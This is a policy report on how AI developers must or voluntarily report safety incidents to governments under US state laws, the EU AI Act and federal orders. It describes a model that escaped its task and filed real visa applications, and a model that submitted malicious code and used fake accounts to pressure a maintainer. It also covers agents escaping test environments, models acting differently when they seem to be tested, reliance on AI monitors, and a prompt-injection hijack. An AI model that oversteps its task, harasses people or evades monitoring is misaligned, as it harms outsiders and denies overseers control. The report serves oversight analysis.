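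The public learned more from a lawsuit. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, alleging that the company had run at least five trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents and published only one. GSK settled that August for $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Years later, an independent team got access to the original trial data, including the detailed case forms for about a third of the participants, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. The team reclassified some events from "mood lability" to suicidality, and concluded in 2015 that the trial showed paroxetine to be neither effective nor safe for adolescents.

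The MHRA spent more than four years investigating whether GSK had broken the law by not reporting an important patient safety finding sooner. In 2008 it said that the company should have reported earlier, but that prosecutors couldn't bring a case because the law at the time didn't clearly require companies to report safety findings from trials of unapproved uses.

In both cases, lawsuits forced the companies to hand over internal documents. If a protected reporting channel used a privilege like the one for hospitals' error reports, plaintiffs could still obtain the underlying records. But a rule that blocks lawsuits over anything a company has reported would remove one of the main ways outsiders discovered what Merck and GSK had left out.

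### Opening the files

Scandals like these helped persuade governments and journals to demand more openness. The US had opened a public register of trials in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it before it began. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, according to Turner and colleagues' 2022 update. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post the main results.

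The update concludes that these changes probably played a major part in the better reporting of newer antidepressants, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them. The government has been lax in enforcing the 2007 law. By the time of the update, companies and universities that posted results late had run up more than $5 billion in possible fines, which the government hadn't collected.

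European regulators went further and released the reports themselves. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for its trial reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests, and changed its position only after the European Ombudsman sided with the researchers in 2010. In October 2016 the EMA began publishing the clinical reports behind new drug approvals without waiting for requests. These reports can run to thousands of pages and contain far more about side effects than a journal article. The EMA suspended most of this work in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed it in 2023.

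Companies objected that the reports were trade secrets. PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for muscular dystrophy, and the animal health company MSD argued that a competitor could use their reports to win approval for its own product. They wanted the courts to presume that the reports were confidential as a whole. The EU's General Court rejected this in 2018, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2020. A company that wants to keep a passage secret has to explain specifically how releasing it would cause harm.

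American law has moved the other way. In a 2019 case about supermarkets' income from food stamps, the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold business information. Many lower courts had required proof that releasing the information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court held that agencies can withhold information that a company usually keeps private, at least when the government promised to keep it secret.

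### What AI reporting could borrow

The 15-day rule's definition of a reportable event would be useful for AI. A drug company doesn't have to establish the cause of an event before reporting it, and it checks the drug's public label to decide whether the event is unexpected. AI developers already publish safety reports on many of their models. An agency could require them to report any serious behaviour that is absent from a model's safety report, or worse than the report describes. This would also give developers a reason to write fuller safety reports, since they would then have fewer unexpected events to report urgently. The definition would need to cover near misses, because an AI agency can't wait for thousands of similar injuries to reveal a pattern.

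Periodic reports would help with findings that aren't urgent. Every three months, a developer could list all the dangerous-capability tests it had run, including those that found nothing. The antidepressant trials suggest that such a list is much more reliable if developers tell the agency about tests before starting them. For example, a developer that had registered a test on the control software for water utilities would have to explain what happened to the result. But AI developers often think of new tests as they go, so an agency would have to accept frequent additions and couldn't expect to hear about every quick experiment.

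Doctors and patients can report a drug's side effects to the FDA without asking the manufacturer. Once an AI model is on sale, its users and outside security researchers could likewise report problems with it. Independent reporting is harder to reproduce before release, when the only people who see what a model does are usually the developer's own staff and the evaluators it has invited, all of whom depend on the company for access.

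## What must AI developers tell governments by law?

Most of AI developers' legal reporting duties begin only after a model has done harm. These duties are newer than those of drug companies, which must report an unexpected death within 15 days even if they blame something other than their drug. In the United States, AI developers' duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union and China have their own rules.

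### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the act, defines four narrow kinds of critical safety incident.

Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control (a term the act doesn't define) only if someone dies or is injured. Legislators added this condition by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. It makes little sense for stolen weights, because the thief could have them for a year before anyone was hurt, and the state would want to know on the first day.

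Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the model must have caused it in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage may not qualify under the act if a criminal directs the model through it step by step, because a human supervised the whole attack. The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

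When a model deceives its developer, the developer has to judge whether the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that catches a model switching off a log during routine coding has an obvious incentive to decide that the behaviour doesn't meet this standard.

### Deadlines and contents

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, fifteen days would be too long, so the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That could be the police or a local public safety agency, which may be able to act sooner.

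The short report that a developer sends to the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to explain the cause of the incident. If the developer learns more later, including the cause, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. A drug company, by contrast, has to investigate and report what it finds.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This resembles Grossman's model of disclosure, in which a seller may stay silent but may not lie. A report that left out the worst part of an incident might count as misleading, although a developer can omit a lot from a "short and plain statement."

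Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The emergency office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### Summaries of internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. An unreleased model that writes a company's code or runs its experiments could do serious damage before any customer sees it.

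By default, a developer must send the office a summary every three months. It can choose another "reasonable" schedule without the office's agreement by informing the office in writing. The act doesn't specify what a summary must contain. It also lets the developer decide how to assess internal risks, as long as the developer publishes its approach and follows it.

### Who else in government can read the reports

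Internal-use summaries and incident reports are both exempt from California's public records law, but the government handles them differently. Officials may forward incident reports to the federal government, along with warnings from employees whose job is to manage these risks.

Internal-use summaries probably stay with the state, because the legislature listed the documents that officials may forward and left the summaries out. If a summary showed that an unreleased model had learned to hide its work from monitors, federal officials might hear of it only if the developer chose to tell them. But the act lets "personnel with a specific need to know" read the summaries and doesn't restrict "personnel" to state employees, so someone could argue that a federal official may read them too.

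An incident report that reaches a federal agency falls under federal freedom-of-information law, because California can't exempt documents held by federal agencies. The agency could probably still withhold the report as confidential business information, which a 2019 Supreme Court decision made easier.

Some information might also never reach California. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so a defence contract that bars a developer from discussing a classified project could override its duty to report an incident in that project. The emergency office may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if the federal rule sends nothing to the state. No such federal rule exists yet.

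The anonymised yearly report due from January 2027 goes to the legislature and the governor. If it lists no incidents, they won't know whether nothing happened or nobody reported anything.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident but sets a shorter deadline for reporting one. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's 15 days, but legislators negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the final wording came in an amendment that became law in March 2026.

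The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as its length. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds suspicious logs on day 1 and an investigation confirms a reportable incident on day 20. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is day 4. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on day 20, which would make its deadline day 35.

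Illinois's law, SB 315, also uses the reasonable-belief test and adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. The table compares the three laws, and its Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Feature | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident; 15 days from discovery | Same incidents; 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Same incidents; 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
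| What it must contain | Date, reasons, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same | Same |
| Who may read it | Emergency office; may forward incident reports, but not clearly internal-use summaries | Office in the financial regulator; may forward both | Emergency agency and Attorney General; same limits on forwarding as California |
| What readers may do with it | No use restriction | No use restriction | No use restriction |
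| What happens if a large developer doesn't report | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |

All three states require a warning within 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life, and exempt the reports from their public records laws. New York's first yearly summary is due from January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

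Under New York's law, developers report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has experience with confidential files. The office has to consider passing what it receives to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties. The office can also write rules that require more, such as an account of what a developer learned after an incident. If a developer reports under an equivalent federal rule instead, New York still gets a copy. Large developers have to register with the office and pay its running costs.

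The Illinois auditors will see more than the state does. A developer must give them everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though it can make them read on its premises and bar them from taking notes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that their report must cover the developer's internal controls and any material deviations from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes a redacted copy and sends the same copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report itself, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

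The act also doesn't clearly require auditors to look for incidents that a developer should have reported and didn't, because the audits test compliance with the section on safety frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would still check whether the developer had followed its own published procedure for identifying incidents.

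Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Developers will therefore probably follow the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, starting in January.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories to the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance another way.

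Developers that have signed the code send the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, two kinds of document. Before a model goes on the European market, they prepare a model report, which describes the risks they looked for, what their tests found, the safeguards, and why they think release is acceptable. The AI Office gets it without redactions unless national security law requires them. The finding about water utilities would belong in this report. Unlike the FDA with a new drug, the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before it goes on sale.

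The other document is a serious-incident report. The first version is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These must include the chain of events and the root cause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that developers must also check sources such as news stories and research papers for incidents they might have missed.

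The next table applies the American and European rules to five invented events. It assumes the model is already on the European market unless noted otherwise.

| Event | Incident report to the three states? | Incident report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| The model wrecks a utility's pumps, doing $20 million of damage but injuring nobody | No | Yes, within 2 days |
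| Developers lose control of the model and someone dies | Yes | Yes, within 10 days |
| An unreleased model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably not |
| A test shows that an unreleased model can attack water utilities | No | No, but the finding belongs in the model report if the developer releases the model |

The European rules cover more kinds of harm, while the American rules are better suited to catching a deceptive model before it hurts anyone. Neither would require a developer to file an incident report about the water-utility test.

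Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to protect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets, source code and information that bears on public security. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

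This is weaker than California's exemption in that people in the EU can request documents from the Commission under a general access law, and the Commission must have a legal ground for refusing. The EU's courts have not yet decided whether AI developers must justify each passage they want to hide, as drug companies must.

The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, which is a much stronger reason to report than California's $1 million. As in the American states, no rule stops the office that receives a developer's reports of problems from using them to start a case against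 it.

### Does the European law cover internal tests?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over them, apply only to models that meet the act's definition. Kodama and Chen note that the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue this puts internal testing beyond the law's reach. If they are right, a developer would not have to send the EU an incident report when an unreleased model escaped from a test, and the Commission could not use the act to inspect that model.

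The wording supports the lawyers, but other parts of the act weigh against their reading. A separate exemption for testing before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. The lawyers could reply that the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data. An escape is an accident, so it doesn't fit that definition well.

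The act's preamble also suggests that a company's purely internal use of its own model should be exempt from the rules only if it doesn't affect people's rights. That would help the Commission if a model got into files containing personal data, but courts can use a preamble only to interpret a law, not as a rule in itself. The Commission can also point out that developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which may happen during training. It would be odd to require early notice of a model and then ignore the model until release, although the notice could be meant only to help officials prepare.

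The exemption looks strongest for a model that a company has only tested, and much weaker for one that its staff rely on every day, since a model that writes most of a company's software is hard to call a prototype. The exemption may also only delay disclosure, because a developer that later releases the model has to describe its risks in the model report. If the developer never releases the model, the AI Office may never learn about it.

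The Commission may soon have to take a position. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

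### The revoked federal order and China's rules

The United States had a federal reporting duty for almost 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the federal government their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. The order mentioned tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, so it would have covered the water-utility finding. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required regular reports. The state laws kept the computing threshold but do not require developers to hand over test results.

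China's reporting duties mostly concern content. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require a company that finds its AI service producing illegal material to remove the material, adjust the model where necessary and report to the authorities. The company must also report users who misuse the service. The institute notes that these rules don't directly concern catastrophic risks. They also don't apply to models that a company hasn't offered to the Chinese public, so they don't cover the kind of internal testing that is in dispute in Europe. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Such incidents could include an attack by an AI agent. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it also has government contacts available around the clock for risks such as biological and cyber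 threats.

### Are developers complying?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. An official from the emergency office told the same hearing that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had not met the thresholds either.

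Outsiders would therefore learn little about compliance from a lack of incident reports. The internal-use summaries are a better test because they are due even when nothing goes wrong. On the default schedule, a large developer that was assessing its internal use should have sent at least two by the time of the hearing. The emergency office can easily count them, but they aren't among the documents that officials may forward to the legislature, so even the chair of the responsible committee may have no right to read them.

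Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more hopeful. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, by trusting companies to disclose their practices and giving government bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

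The act's text mostly supports the advocacy group. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to inspect a developer's records or rerun its tests. The Attorney General can investigate and has opened an inquiry into the OpenAI attack, but did so after the company itself had disclosed it. The Carnegie report accepts that much depends on how California carries out the law, including how officials sort the incident information they receive, and that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to the report has since moved to the emergency office, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI, all of which have a direct interest in how the law is carried out.

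California may soon require developers to report more. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The state had by then passed two laws that set standards for outside evaluators, but neither requires companies to use such evaluators. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing during training and after release, and a power for the state to order a model shut down in an emergency. The legislature would have to pass new laws before developers had to report anything more.

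## What do AI developers tell governments voluntarily, and what becomes of it?

Developers tell governments a good deal that no law requires them to disclose. They let officials test unreleased models, promise in their safety policies to pass on certain findings, and report some incidents that fall below every legal threshold. The water-utility finding would have to reach officials in one of these ways, since neither US state law nor EU law would require a developer to file an incident report about it.

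### Access to unreleased models

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in May 2026 it extended the scheme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By October it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as federal agencies had begun to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI".

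Companies often give the centre a version of a model with reduced safeguards. An ordinary version might refuse to write an attack on a water utility, and the tester couldn't tell whether it was capable of writing one. With the refusals removed, the tester can measure what a criminal could do after stealing the model or getting around its training.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testing had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other defences made the flaws harmless. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a technique that hijacks a model through text it reads, and took control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

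The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models on similar terms. It attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. For this work it used unpublished details of how the safeguards worked and versions of the models without some of their guardrails. These examples are encouraging, but OpenAI chose to make them public, and did so after it had made repairs.

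Officials who can run a test themselves don't have to take the company's word for the result, but access to a model doesn't reveal what the company already knows about it. A government team with three weeks and a list of standard tests may never think to give the model the control software for water utilities. If the developer has done so and withholds the result, the team could finish its work without learning of the flaw.

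The Congressional Research Service also points out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for any public account of the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

### Promises to notify

Some companies have also promised to volunteer findings. Anthropic committed in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to notifying a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set a higher threshold for reporting. A model had to reach a dangerous level of capability and pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and the company said only that it would "aim to" share information with the authorities in that case.

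In the water-utility case, Anthropic's promise would require a company to tell the government once it decided that the model needed better safeguards, however good those safeguards turned out to be. Google DeepMind's would let a company that trusted its safeguards say nothing, even though an official would most want to check how good they are.

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can now face penalties for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a firm promise there to notify the government could become a legal duty. The act doesn't require companies to make this promise, however, and a cautious lawyer would now advise them to write "aim to" or leave the promise out.

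### What companies tell each other

Developers have a more detailed arrangement for warning one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as a way of getting around safeguards;
- threats to models, such as a group that is trying to steal one;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

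The water-utility finding belongs in the last category. A company that receives it may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. California's incident channel has no such restriction. The restriction addresses the fear that a warning will help a rival build a better product, but it can't stop the rival from learning that such a model is possible.

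Six companies have taken part so far: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum reported in May 2026 that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no examples. The Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so a company's five competitors could learn of a dangerous capability before any official does.

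The Forum says companies share less when they expect a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. Competitors are easier to confide in than a regulator because they can't fine each other, but they also have no authority to order a utility to repair its software.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave national security agencies a larger role in voluntary testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several departments to develop classified benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

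The order also called for a voluntary framework, due within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The public might not get the model until later.

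This access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves their content to the framework. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to sue under another law or a separate contract.

The order rules out using these provisions to require developers to get a licence or any other permission before releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without breaking the order.

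The framework covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order also concerns access to models and contains no request that developers share their own findings.

A separate part of the order, better suited to the water-utility flaw, directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws and coordinate their repair. A developer could report the flaw there without saying much about the model that found it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

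It also warns that storing sensitive details of models on federal computers would create a target for attackers. The testing could miss risks if major developers don't take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short.

### A framework the public can't read

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not publish the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmarks classified but has no such provision for the framework. Asked about this, an official replied that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

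That describes the government's discretion more than it gives a reason for using it. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

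The White House has shown the framework to developers but withheld it from everyone else. One reasonable argument for keeping a test secret is that a developer that knows the pass mark can train a model to score just below it, but that is a reason to hide the benchmarks from developers.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release and that some technical detail should stay classified. De Mooy compares this with export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Under a similar approach, the public would know which kinds of capability lead to a review, how long a review can last, who chooses the trusted partners and how a developer can appeal.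 About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, and the government had not published its criteria for choosing them.

De Mooy also wants yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes. If the government reported that it had reviewed 12 models and restricted two, a foreign spy would learn almost nothing about how to attack a water utility, but Congress could at least ask about the two restricted models.

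It is also unclear how voluntary the process is. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, and they stayed off for 19 days. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, which went to a limited group for two weeks before its wider release. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they expect to fare worse if they resist.

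If officials can hold up a release even without seeing the model, a developer gains little by refusing to show it to them, and may annoy them. But showing them a worrying result gives them a reason to intervene. Developers will therefore probably hand over the model, because officials would notice a refusal, but say less about their own tests, where an omission would go unnoticed.

### The halt to publication

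Days after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining in CAISI. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role, but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because other researchers build on its work.

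CAISI has continued to publish some work. NIST lists assessments since then of two models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both developed by the Chinese company Z.ai. It also lists a joint exercise with the UK institute, advice on handling incidents, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

CAISI could easily assess Z.ai's models and publish the results. The company had released the weights, so CAISI didn't need to ask for access and had no confidentiality promise to keep. An unfavourable assessment of a Chinese model also suits American policy, and Budd praises CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

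CAISI used to publish more about American models. In late 2024, it and the UK institute published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, but only a few are public. Someone who read only those could easily conclude that security weaknesses are mainly a problem with Chinese models. Doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials were in a similar position, although companies and journals had selected those trials.

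CAISI might still get less access to a developer's models after publishing an embarrassing result. Companies give it versions of their models that they would never release, and nothing compels them to continue. Outsiders don't know how much publication affects access, but the two institutes kept getting access after their 2024 reports.

### The UK's account of its own incident

The UK institute has shown that a government tester can publish an embarrassing result about a named American model. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, describes a July test in which the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm had resulted.

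The institute then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so they might behave worse in situations that don't look like tests. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

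The account was useful to outsiders and gave attackers very little, because it describes how a model behaved, which nobody can use to break into anything. It also embarrassed the institute, which had left a dangerous model connected to the internet.

The institute may have had less choice about publishing than this suggests, because the attack reached a stranger's project and the maintainer could have disclosed it first. A worrying result from a properly sealed test would have been much easier to keep private, and the October account doesn't show how often the UK institute publishes such results.

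### The October 2026 practices

American agencies have also begun to say which events they want developers to report. In October the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day three agencies published advice on the same subject, which they called voluntary.

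Three of the ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) concern reporting: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". The last calls for telling the public about an incident, which is more than California's law provides for.

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. An agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. A near miss is an event that carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

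These definitions cover much more than the state laws do. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, so California's law would not have required a report, but Anthropic reported the case to the government anyway. Under the October definitions it was a control incident, because the model had left the task it was given.

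If the invented developer's model escaped from its test and reached a real utility's login page, that would be a control incident under the October definitions, because an agent that breaks its operator's controls counts even if it affects nobody outside. Most people would call it a near miss, but under the definitions a near miss would be something like an engineer finding the hole in the network an hour before the test.

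The original water-utility finding fits neither definition, because the security team asked the model to look for flaws and it did. The definitions also leave out attacks that a criminal directs. They deal with models that disobey, so the government still has to learn about dangerous abilities in obedient models some other way.

The document can't offer much legal protection, because advice from agencies can't stop a customer from suing or a state from imposing a penalty. A company that reports an incident has to rely on existing laws, such as the exemption for business secrets in freedom-of-information law and the 2015 cybersecurity act. The act would probably cover a report of a software flaw that an agent exploited, but it is much less clear whether it would cover an account of why the company's own monitoring failed.

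The difference between "must" and "voluntary" leaves developers unsure what they are required to do. De Mooy notes, in discussing the June order, that a president can't create new duties by executive order without a law behind them, and the same limit should apply to a White House task force. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing information about incidents as an area for future work.

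Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. The advice followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. Chris Painter, who heads the evaluation group METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because the records are too long for people to read.

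The agencies therefore advise companies not to depend on AI monitors alone and to work with independent auditors. They also want companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents. NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt these practices. If they do, more incidents should become known, and a company with good records of an incident will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about it.

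### The cryptography findings

The most important voluntary report so far is the one that OpenAI and Anthropic made about weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet.

The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December, in two notices that were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the codes that keep sensitive information secret.

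Both notices could be true, because a threat might be serious for a few valuable targets, or for everyone in five years, without being both immediate and widespread. But readers had to work that out for themselves, and neither the government nor the companies had told them which codes were affected.

The NSA told operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the move the same day. The Financial Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had found the cryptographic weaknesses, and the two companies confirmed this on 5 December, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

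In their joint statement, the companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the dates. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. Anthropic said it had looked for such attacks because early discovery gives defenders time to act. The statement gives no separate reason for withholding the dates.

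The companies' actions suggest more urgency than their statements do. They are moving their own systems to the newer codes by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. American and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as their goal, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026). A bank deciding how worried to be could reasonably give more weight to the companies' schedule than to the phrase "no immediate threat".

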